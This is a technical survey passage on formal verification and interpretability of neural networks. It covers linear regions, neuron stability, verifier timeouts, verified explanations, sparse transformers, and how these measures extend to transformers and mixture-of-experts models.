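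An auditor with thousands of queries would also want to know which are worth running to the end. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict whether a verifier would settle a query within 600 seconds. They used three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, with up to eleven benchmarks each. Every ten seconds, a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, estimated the chance of a timeout. The method stopped the query if the estimate exceeded 99%.

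Some of the classifier's inputs are available before the search starts:

- the margin at the original, unaltered image
- the smallest margin that an adversarial attack found
- the first bounds on the output
- the number of unstable neurons

Other measures describe the search while it is running. They include the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the depth of the search tree and the current lower bound.

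The method reduced total running time by 64% on average, with savings ranging from 95% on one benchmark with α,β-CROWN to almost nothing on another with Oval. It correctly identified 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the queries that the verifier would have solved after the first ten seconds. With α,β-CROWN, the number of solved queries fell by only 17 out of 5,785.

The number of unstable neurons contributed little to these predictions. Kaulen and colleagues assessed each input by calculating its Shapley value, which measures how much it contributes to individual predictions, and by repeating the experiments without it. Measures of the search tree mattered most for all three verifiers. The first bounds on the output were useful mainly early in the search. These bounds and the attack margin were especially important on two small fully connected networks, where α,β-CROWN also used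 mixed-integer programming. The margin at the original image mattered mainly for VeriNet, possibly because VeriNet's own attack is weak.

Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the number of unstable neurons had little influence because it limits the depth of the search tree, and the verifiers ran out of time long before they reached that limit. The count may also add little once a classifier has the first bounds on the output, because those bounds already reflect the relaxation error that unstable neurons cause. Another possible reason is that each classifier learned from queries about a single network, so the count could vary only between images, not between architectures or training methods. The result therefore does not contradict the correlation across Tjeng and colleagues' networks.

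Predicting the running time itself was harder. Kaulen and colleagues trained a second model to do this ten seconds into each query, using the unstable count, the margins, the first bounds and information from the search so far. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 and 0.93 on the two small fully connected networks but −0.37 on a large convolutional MNIST network, although very few queries there were still running after ten seconds. They concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough for practical use.

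## Does having fewer or larger linear regions make a network easier to interpret?

With larger regions, the explanation of one prediction is valid for more inputs, but there is no good evidence that people or automated tools understand a network better when it has fewer regions. A region's formula can be exact but unreadable, and thousands of regions can have formulas so similar that one could replace them all. There is better evidence that sparse weights make a network readable. Stable neurons help in another way, by speeding up the verifier that some explanation methods rely on.

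### How OpenBox explains a prediction

A region's exact formula can serve as an explanation because its weights show how much each input counts for or against a class. Many other methods only approximate the network. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input.

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, builds a list of exact linear classifiers in four steps:

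1. Run a training example through the network and record which neurons are on.
2. If this activation pattern is new, multiply the weight matrices together, leaving out the neurons that are off. The result is the region's linear classifier.
3. Write down the inequality that each neuron's state imposes on the input, and discard those that follow from the others. The rest are the region's borders.
4. Repeat for the remaining training examples.

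OpenBox explains a prediction by showing the weights of the classifier for the region that contains the input. It uses the weights in the inequalities that define the region's borders to explain why the input belongs there. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of training examples, because it never searches for regions without data.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks that told ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small images. Each network had 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons. On samples of 600 test images, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's linear models often gave different ones, especially for coats and pullovers. For about half the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation for the image and its nearest neighbour. Setting the pixels with the most weight in OpenBox's explanations to zero also changed the network's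 predictions more than doing the same with LIME's.

They then trained networks with two constraints, which kept the weights from being negative and pushed many of them to zero.

| Task | Training | Regions | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots and bags | Ordinary | 78 | 99.9 |
| Boots and bags | Constrained | 3 | 99.9 |
| Coats and pullovers | Ordinary | 23 | 86.8 |
| Coats and pullovers | Constrained | 18 | 86.7 |

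The ordinary network's weights for coats and pullovers looked cluttered. With the constraints, the weights highlighted recognisable parts of the clothes, such as the collar of a coat or the shoulders of a pullover. Chu and colleagues judged this improvement by looking at the pictures themselves and did not test it on users. The number of regions fell only from 23 to 18 on this task, so the drop is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The constraints probably helped by removing the many small positive and negative weights scattered across the image.

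In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, a single region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so the network was almost a linear classifier. That region's classifier was right on 89.4% of its images, so it would be right on at least 88.0% of all the training images even if it failed on the other 126. Chu and colleagues' logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, reached only 84.7%. A better linear classifier was evidently available, so most of the network's advantage over logistic regression on the training images did not depend on having several regions. They suggest that the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest, but this can explain only a small part of its success.

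### Merging regions into a few models

Sudjianto and colleagues extract the same formulas as OpenBox, a process they call unwrapping the network, and then try to shorten the list, which can be very long. They trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on a credit dataset with 35 variables. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of these regions held either a single record or records of only one class. A smaller network for house prices had 155 regions for about 400 homes, and 52.9% of the regions held a single home. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas for such small regions unreliable and their own interpretation tools unsuitable for them.

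They address this by merging regions. The program groups nearby regions with similar formulas, adds the smallest groups to their nearest large neighbours, and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. The next table gives averages over 100 repetitions for two classification tasks. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Data | Linear models after merging | Network's test AUC | Merged model's test AUC |
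|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Points on two concentric circles | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |

On the credit records, one or two linear models did slightly better than a network with thousands of regions, so the number of regions was almost useless as a measure of how complicated the task was. Separating the two circles does require a curved boundary, and merging regions reduced accuracy on that task.

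In a case study on home loans, a network with two layers of five neurons had 62 regions. Merging reduced these to three, each with its own linear model, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The first model covered 85% of the loans and relied mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The second covered mostly loans that ended in default, and its most important variable was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the third, which covered mostly sound loans, it mattered whether the loan dated from before the financial crisis. A bank can compare these three models with what its staff know about lending.

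However, the merged model's coefficients come from a new fit to the data, so they explain the original network only approximately. This is fine for a bank that can replace the network with the simpler model, but an auditor who must examine the network already in use would still need to check how far the two differ.

### How far an explanation carries

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, start from the instability of the derivatives people use to explain predictions. In the three-neuron network, for example, a slope-based explanation would switch from "x matters" to "x does not matter" at x = 0.5, although the output barely changes there.

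Networks can be trained to have larger linear regions, as experiments with residual and recurrent networks on image and sequence data have shown. Larger regions help an examiner because each explanation applies to more inputs, but they do not make the explanation itself any easier to read.

Barua and colleagues measured a different kind of stability by explaining the same 15 test examples 50 times with different random seeds and comparing each method's rankings of the input features across runs. Their own method, Re3, computes the region's formula exactly, so its rankings were identical every time. On a dataset of emails with 57 features, the average rank correlation was only 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP, another widely used method. Re3's consistency comes from exact calculation, so a network with tiny regions would have it too. The test did not measure whether two similar inputs receive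 similar explanations.

Barua and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a separate experiment on iris flowers, where they estimated how far each flower's measurements could change before some neuron switched. The median distance was 0.145 in a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 in one with three, on a scale where each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. These values are only rough estimates because, for deeper layers, the formula measures distance in the previous layer's outputs instead of in the original measurements.

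Explanations can also fail for the inputs an auditor most wants to understand. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that an image and its adversarial example lie in different linear regions, and that moving from the image towards the adversarial example crossed more regions than moving the same distance in a random direction. The linear formula the network applies to the original image therefore can't fully explain why it misclassifies the altered one. Robustly trained networks had markedly fewer region changes near the test images.

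### Inputs with a region to themselves

The consistency of these explanations has little value if hardly any inputs share a region. When Barua and colleagues applied their method to fully connected networks on MNIST, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one for every image. On Fashion-MNIST, they found between 4,220 and 8,678, depending on depth. Someone examining the MNIST networks would have to read a new set of 784 weights for nearly every image.

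When a convolutional network first reduced each image to 128 features, and only the regions of the layers after it were counted, the number of regions on MNIST fell to between 3,227 and 6,623. On Fashion-MNIST, the same step raised the number for the shallowest network from 4,220 to 6,523. After this step, the formulas apply to learned features, which also need explaining.

Inputs share regions far more often when there are few variables and a lot of data. Barua and colleagues also trained a network with 28 hidden neurons on a health survey with 16 variables. About 203,000 training records fell into 1,456 regions, an average of about 140 records per region.

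A list of regions from the training data can also be incomplete. In the deepest network for classifying emails, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails. OpenBox can add a formula whenever a new region turns up, but an examiner who had studied the original list would have missed nearly half the formulas the network used on the test emails.

### Neighbouring regions that compute almost the same thing

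A long list of formulas is less of a problem if most of them are nearly identical. The formula barely changes at a border if the neuron that switches there has little influence on the output. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a case where the formula may not change at all, in which every neuron in some layer is off on both sides of the border.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) tested whether the number of linear regions reflects how nonlinear a network is. It compared the network's output along a straight line between two inputs with a linear interpolation between the outputs at the two ends. The area between the two graphs, called the absolute deviation, is zero if the network is linear along the path, however many region borders the path crosses.

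In the three-neuron network, the slope along the path from x = −0.5 to x = 1.5 drops from 2 to 0 halfway, and the absolute deviation is 1. If the slope dropped only from 2 to 1.9, the deviation would be 0.05. The path crosses two regions in both cases, but the second function is 20 times closer to linear.

Gamba and colleagues measured the number of linear regions and the absolute deviation in two types of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18. They took the measurements along 1,024 closed paths, each connecting shifted copies of a training image. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and its training. They then gave 20% of the training images random labels, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. Absolute deviation rose on nearly every path in both networks, while the number of regions rose on 95% of the paths in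 ResNet18 and on none in VGG8.

In ResNet18 classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data, the number of regions grew steadily with network width. Absolute deviation rose until the network was just large enough to fit all the training labels, and then fell along with the test error. The largest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to linear than the medium-sized ones, because their neighbouring regions were more alike.

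This means that the number of noticeably different formulas matters more for interpretation than the number of regions, and it explains why merging worked so well on the credit records. But Gamba and colleagues measured nonlinearity along short paths near the data and did not ask anyone to interpret the networks, so a low absolute deviation is not evidence of readability either.

### Regions as units of meaning

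Another proposal is to keep all the regions and use them to organise what a network has learned. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call the activation regions polytopes, because they have flat sides, and study them in a hidden layer's activation space instead of pixel space.

Black and colleagues begin with the shortcomings of two other units of analysis, neurons and directions. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as the one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of neurons that together represent one feature. If a direction had a fixed meaning, scaling up a layer's activations should strengthen the feature without changing it. But scaling can switch neurons in later layers on or off. When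 Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

Within one linear region, no later neuron switches on or off, so moving in a given direction has the same effect everywhere in the region. Adjacent regions usually differ in the state of only one neuron, so they should treat their inputs similarly. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions that transform their inputs in similar ways, and they tested three predictions of this proposal.

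**Regions should have a single meaning even where neurons have several.** Black and colleagues grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and in the language model GPT2-small. Most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping by on/off patterns alone, ignoring the size of the activations, also produced meaningful groups. However, the directions they found in the same networks with a standard decomposition method also largely had single meanings, so regions were not needed to find such features.

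"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tests the prediction that region borders are denser between different classes than within one class. It measures density as the number of neurons that change state between the activations of two images, divided by the distance between those activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for two images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show this difference.

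The prediction that a network's classification would change where borders are dense largely failed. When the activations of an image were scaled up or down, the borders were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, but the classification often changed at much larger scales, where there were few borders.

Black and colleagues are unsure whether the approach is worth the effort. If networks mostly represent features as directions that have the same meaning everywhere, studying the regions adds little. Grouping the regions has not yet produced features that an examiner can understand individually. GPT2-small has no exact linear regions, because its activation function is smooth.

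Gamba and colleagues' results support the assumption that neighbouring regions can act alike, but the polytope lens gives no reason to prefer a network with fewer regions. If the borders between regions help separate different meanings, removing them could discard some of what the network has learned.

### Do people do better with fewer regions?

No published study appears to have tested whether fewer or larger linear regions make a network easier for people or automated tools to interpret. The closest evidence is about how many calculations a person has to do.

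In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny ReLU network, all with two to five inputs. They first calculated the model's output by hand, following step-by-step instructions. Then they saw the same model with one input slightly changed and had to give the new output. For the regression and the network, they could look at their earlier calculations but were not given a form for redoing them. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

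| Model | First output correct (%) | Output after the change correct (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

A logistic regression has a single linear formula, which makes it similar to a network with one region. Participants predicted the effect of a change better for the regression than for the network, where they did no better than chance. This is consistent with the idea that fewer regions help, but the experiment can't show that the number of regions caused the difference, because the network also required many more calculations and participants never saw the linear formula for the input's region.

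Logistic regression is a single linear formula, and here it had at most five inputs. More than a third of the participants still got its output wrong, even though they had instructions and could use a calculator. A region's formula for a small MNIST image has 784 inputs, so nobody could calculate its output this way.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. People took longer on models with more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. People's accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regressions and neural networks, possibly because those models varied too little in size. In earlier experiments that Slack and colleagues cite, Lage and colleagues similarly found that more complex sets of decision rules slowed people down but did not clearly make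 them less accurate.

A direct test would compare networks with the same accuracy, inputs and number of nonzero weights but different numbers of regions. It would measure how well people or automated interpreters predict each network's output on new inputs or find a planted error.

### Explanations that a verifier can prove

Interpretation does depend on verification in one case. Some methods explain a prediction by finding a small set of input features that, if held fixed, guarantee the prediction however the other features vary within a given range. These methods need a verifier to prove the guarantee.

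A simple version goes through the features one at a time. Suppose a model has three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1x₃,

and predicts "high" when g exceeds 0.8. For the input (1, 1, 1), g is 2.1. The method first lets x₃ vary and asks the verifier whether the prediction can change. The smallest possible output is 2, so x₃ is unnecessary. Letting x₂ vary as well lowers the minimum to 1, which is still above 0.8. If x₁ also varies, the output can fall to 0, so x₁ has to stay fixed. The explanation is that x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee "high", whatever the other two inputs are.

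This takes one query per feature, or 784 queries for one MNIST image. The explanation would take over two hours at ten seconds per query, and 13 minutes at one second per query. Slow verification can also leave unnecessary features in the explanation. If the verifier runs out of time on x₂, the method has to keep x₂ even though it is unnecessary. A network with more stable neurons can therefore yield explanations that are shorter and quicker to compute.

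High neuron stability on a tiny input range may be of little help. If the network is robust on the whole range, all the features can vary at once without changing the prediction, so the explanation is empty. An informative explanation needs a range wide enough for the prediction to change, and fewer neurons are stable on a wider range.

Recent work mostly reduces the computation needed for the queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* tests features in batches where possible and reuses information from earlier queries. It also defines a kind of explanation that allows for inconclusive answers. Together, these two changes let it handle networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan, Katz and colleagues (2025), replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set of features sufficient for the small network is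 also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude to give a good explanation, the method enlarges it step by step.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) extends the idea from input features to parts of the network itself. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on some task, and they usually check it on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous range.

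All these methods benefit from easier verification, whatever makes it easier. That is no reason to think that a network with more stable neurons is more readable in itself. A person given a proved set of 300 pixels may still not know what the network detected in them.

### Sparse weights as an alternative

A network can have billions of linear regions and still be easy to interpret. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and one layer of 40 neurons, where each neuron receives only one input and each input goes to two neurons. The output is then a sum of 20 separate curves, each with two bends, and a person can understand the network by looking at 20 small graphs. But the two bends divide each input's range into three parts, so the network has 3²⁰ linear regions, or about 3.5 billion, generally with a different formula in each. The network is readable because most of the possible connections are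 missing.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same principle to language models. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of each network as they could while preserving its ability to do simple tasks in Python code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar overall performance.

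Some circuits were small enough to describe in full. One of them closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one.

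This evidence is more direct than any for region counts, because Gao and colleagues changed the sparsity and measured the size of the resulting explanation. They did not test whether other people find the circuits easier to understand, and the tasks were simple. Sparse models also need far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and small circuits, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

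## Can these measures be applied to transformers and other large models?

Neither measure, as originally defined, applies to transformers. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, generally have no linear regions, and under a strict definition of stability almost every smooth unit is unstable. Researchers have proposed looser versions of both measures, but there is little evidence that these predict anything. Verifiers also handle only models far smaller than deployed ones. The vision transformers in the main robustness benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

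### Why the region count breaks down

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each as a vector. In every layer, an attention step mixes the vectors, and a feedforward step then processes each vector separately.

Attention gives each token a score for every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by s, the higher-scoring one gets the weight 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a curve with no straight stretch. The weights multiply vectors that also depend on the input. Normalisation, another standard step, divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged.

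A transformer's feedforward steps usually use smooth activation functions. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Swish computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) lists SwiGLU for the Llama 3 language models, GELU for Gemma 3 and Swish for Qwen 3.

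All these functions are analytic, meaning a power series describes them around every point. An analytic function that is affine on even a small patch of full dimension is affine everywhere. A transformer built from such functions therefore has no linear region unless the whole model is a single affine function. Definitions that require regions of full dimension give a count of zero, and definitions based on activation patterns have no on/off states to record.

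Troxell and colleagues define a count that also works for smooth networks: the smallest number of convex pieces that cover the input box such that, on each piece, the margin stays within a tolerance δ of some affine function. For a ReLU network, this count is at most the number of activation regions in the box, so a single ReLU needs at most two pieces at any tolerance. For a smooth network, the count depends on δ. For example, covering x² from −1 to 1 takes 8 pieces with a tolerance of 0.01 and 71 with a tolerance of 0.0001, because the best affine function on an interval of length h stays within h²/8 of x².

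Troxell and colleagues set δ in proportion to the box's radius and the margin's greatest steepness, with a factor τ that the user chooses. They then prove that, up to a constant, the logarithm of the count is at most

d × log(1 + √(2β/τ)),

where d is the number of inputs and β measures how fast the gradient can change, relative to the box and the steepness. Because d multiplies the logarithm, the bound is of little use for images. With 3,072 inputs and β equal to half of τ, it already allows 2³⁰⁷² pieces. In practice, Troxell and colleagues estimate the count from samples, with the local-region complexity in their Difficulty Profile.

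### When is a curved unit stable?

In Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues define stability without referring to on and off. A neuron is stable if its relaxation is exact, meaning that the lines above and below its activation function coincide over the neuron's whole interval. For ReLU, this is the usual definition. The lines can only coincide if the graph is straight on the interval, and GELU's graph isn't straight on any interval. Every GELU unit whose pre-activation varies at all is therefore unstable, and the stable share of a GELU network is zero on practically every box.

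Zhou and colleagues add that verifiers typically relax smooth functions with several straight segments, and that a unit is then unstable if its input interval spans at least two of them. But GELU is still curved within a segment, so the gap between it and the relaxation is small there, not zero. The number of stable units would also depend on where the verifier's designer placed the segments.

The obvious fix is to call a unit stable if its gap is below some threshold. The table shows the smallest gap that two parallel lines can achieve for ReLU and GELU. The last column shows the largest difference between the function's slopes on the interval, which is the quantity Troxell and colleagues use.

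| Pre-activation range | ReLU gap | GELU gap | GELU slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 4.9 to 5.1 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.000007 |

A threshold separates the first row from the last, which the strict definition can't do. But two reasonable thresholds give different results for the GELU unit in the second row, which is stable with a limit of 0.01 on the gap but unstable with a limit of 0.1 on the slope change. The slope rule has the advantage of exactly matching the usual definition for ReLU, whose slope changes by either 0 or 1.

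Any such threshold loses the guarantees that make stability useful in ReLU networks. If every ReLU neuron is stable, the network is affine on the box and one linear calculation answers the query. A thousand GELU units with gaps of 0.001 would all fall below a threshold of 0.01, but if each feeds the output with a weight of 1, together they can loosen the bound by 1. The maximum of 2ᵁ cases no longer applies either, because choosing one side of a split doesn't make a curved unit linear.

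The gap also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a SwiGLU unit, doubling the weights of the second sum and halving the unit's outgoing weights doubles the gap without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor could correct for this by multiplying each gap by its effect on the output, much as Han and Kim scored neurons for grafting. The result would estimate how loose the verifier's bounds are, which is probably more useful than a stable share, but it would no longer be a count of neurons.

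### Splitting a curved function

Verifiers can still use branch and bound on smooth networks. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, a method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU neuron is linear on both sides of zero, so zero is the one sensible split point. For a curved function, GenBaB has to choose the split point, and each side needs a new relaxation.

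Before verifying anything, GenBaB goes through a grid of possible intervals. For each one, it finds the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores that point in a lookup table. This took 746 seconds for vision transformers and is needed only once per model. During the search, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much each possible split would improve the final bound.

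Attention also requires splits on products. Suppose x and y each range from 0 to 1. When both are 0.5, the standard planes that bound xy allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the product is 0.25. Splitting the range of x in half halves the largest gap between the planes. Further splits shrink the gap, but no finite number of splits eliminates it.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 1/255, with 300 seconds per image. They left out images that a simple bounding method could already prove and images for which an attack found a counterexample. They used three four-layer GELU networks, with layer widths ranging from 100 to 500 units. Splitting raised the number of proofs per 100 images from 44 to 82 in the narrowest network, from 33 to 65 in the middle one and from 27 to 39 in the widest. Choosing the split points in advance, rather than always splitting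 in the middle, accounted for 3 to 8 of these proofs.

The next table shows the number of images proved robust for four small vision transformers. Their feedforward steps use ReLU, so Shi and colleagues could compare splitting only the ReLU neurons with splitting every kind of nonlinearity.

| Layers and attention heads | Images tested | No splitting | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
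| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting only the ReLU neurons gave 213 of the 220 additional proofs. Splitting neurons that are unstable in the ordinary sense is therefore still useful for verifying transformers that keep ReLU, even though attention and division remain nonlinear after every neuron's state is fixed. But the comparison doesn't test whether a transformer with fewer unstable neurons is easier to verify.

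### Stable attention

Attention has discrete patterns of its own, such as which token gets the highest score. In one of VeriStress-GT's constructions, Troxell and colleagues guarantee that this choice stays the same throughout the input box. They compute the gap between the highest score and each other score at the original input, and a limit on how much each gap can change within the box. If every gap is larger than its limit, the highest-scoring token stays the same for each token.

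A token that always gets the highest attention score resembles a stable neuron, but attention is still not linear. With scores of 2 and 1, two tokens get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the scores change to 1.1 and 1, the first token still ranks highest, but the weights become 0.52 and 0.48. If the tokens carry the values 10 and 0, the output falls from 7.3 to 5.2. Troxell and colleagues therefore also require the top token's margin to exceed a separate limit on how much the output can drift.

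The second construction comes closer to true stability. It uses linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler formula for the weights, and requires one token's weight to be at least ρ times the sum of all the others. That token then has at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the total weight, or 90% if ρ is 9. The limit on the output's drift includes a term equal to 2/(1 + ρ) times the largest distance between the dominant token's value vector and any other. As ρ grows, this term approaches zero and attention comes closer to copying one token's value vector, which is a linear operation. An auditor could in principle measure, over a set of inputs, how close each attention head comes to copying.

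These constructions give only sufficient conditions for robustness, in networks built to satisfy them. They don't show how often attention in a trained language model is this stable. Attention heads that spread their weight over many tokens may be less stable.

### Active neurons and experts

Some developers retrain language models with ReLU in place of a smooth activation, mainly so that the computer can skip neurons that are off, since they contribute nothing. Each feedforward step is then a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so activation patterns, regions and stability are exactly defined over the vectors that enter that step. Pérez-Corral and colleagues found that patterns settle earlier than weights, including in the ReLU layers of transformers, so recording such patterns is practical.

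Activation sparsity figures from efficiency tests can't be used as a measure of how many neurons are stable. Sparsity is the share of neurons that are off for a given input, whereas a neuron is stable if it stays on or stays off across a whole set of inputs. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and each token turns on 500 of them, so 95% are off. If two tokens turn on entirely different neurons, then at least 1,000 neurons are unstable on any set that contains both tokens. A layer whose neurons are always on has no sparsity, but all of its neurons are stable.

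Mixture-of-experts models have a coarser pattern. Each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router typically scores the experts with a linear function and picks those with the highest scores. The vectors it sends to the same set of experts therefore satisfy linear inequalities, so they form a convex, flat-sided region much like an activation region. With eight experts and two choices per token, each layer has 28 possible sets. Over 32 layers, one token has 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, conceivable routes.

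Even when the route is fixed, the computation inside the experts and the attention between them remain nonlinear. Crossing a border can also have a larger effect than it does in a ReLU network, whose output never jumps. At the border between two sets of experts, two experts have equal scores, and the router replaces one with the other while the first still has substantial weight. The output can therefore change abruptly, and a verifier has to cover both experts' outputs wherever the route is unstable. Routing stability is thus plausibly linked to how much computation verification takes, but this is an argument from how the models work, not an experimental result.

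### An exact linear map at one input

Golden approaches the problem from the other direction and asks for a linear map that reproduces a language model's output for a single prompt. The method runs the model on the prompt and freezes three things at the values they take there: the divisor in each normalisation, the Swish factor in each SwiGLU unit, and the attention weights. Everything that remains is linear. Because many open models have no bias terms, the predicted output vector is then a sum over the input tokens,

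y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is a token's vector and Jᵢ is a matrix that the program obtains by differentiating the frozen model. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian.

The reconstruction is almost perfect, with a relative error of about one part in a million using 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand using 16-bit numbers. Golden applied the method to six model families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which is far larger than any model a verifier can handle.

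But the map is exact only for that prompt. For example, Swish outputs 0.73 at z = 1, so freezing the factor there gives the map 0.73z, which is exact at that point. At z = 2 the map gives 1.46, while the true value is 1.76. The map also isn't the best linear approximation near z = 1, because Swish's slope there is 0.93. By contrast, one formula is correct for every input in a linear region of a ReLU network. In the three-neuron example, 2x + 3.5 holds for every x between −0.5 and 0.5.

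Such a map is also weak evidence that a function is simple, because one exists for any function at any nonzero input. For example, z² equals 3z at z = 3. Golden writes that the map would be extremely different a short distance away and that the model is not piecewise linear. "Locally linear" in the title therefore means linear at a point, which does not help prove that a property holds across a box of inputs.

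The map is more useful as an interpretation. Golden decomposed the matrices for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" and found that a few directions accounted for most of their effect. When translated back into tokens, the strongest directions produced words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", although those from early layers were unintelligible. In pilot tests, Golden also used a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to steer other prompts, and the model continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge.

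These are selected examples, and they don't measure how well the map helps anyone predict or correct a model. The full map is also very large. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each token has a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, so an eight-token prompt requires about 75 million numbers. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out part of the explanation. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the map attributes its effect to the other word.

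### What should replace the input box for text?

A box of small changes to an image's pixel values contains other possible images. A language model receives one of a fixed list of vectors for each token, and the points between those vectors correspond to no text. Golden therefore suggests that the neighbourhood around a prompt matters less for language models. A small box around the token vectors may contain no other prompt, and a large one may contain many irrelevant points.

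The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 verification competition, uses sentences from two datasets, one about chatbots disclosing that they aren't human and one about medical advice. Its designers changed characters and words, had a language model paraphrase the sentences, and converted all the versions into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a model that encodes sentences by meaning. Each set to verify is the smallest box that contains the vectors for every version of one sentence.

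This connects the box to meaning only loosely. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of its points need not match any sentence. A paraphrase that the designers didn't generate can also lie outside the box. The proof covers only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes the finished vectors as input. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, which turns the text into those vectors.

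An auditor could instead specify a finite list of prompts, such as every combination of approved synonyms. A neuron is then stable if it keeps the same state on every prompt in the list, which the auditor can check exactly by running the model on each one. But those runs also show whether the property holds, so knowing which neurons are stable saves no verification work. Five options at each of ten positions give about 9.8 million prompts, which is feasible for a small model. With 50 positions there are about 9 × 10³⁴, too many to run, so the auditor again needs a method that reasons about many prompts at once.

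### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks. The table shows six of them, chosen to span the range of sizes and properties.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | Variants of a sentence keep their class |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | Collision-avoidance advice is safe |
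| ViT | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its class |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its class |
| cGAN | Image generator, some with a vision transformer | 500,000–68 million | 5 | A generated car is at the requested distance |
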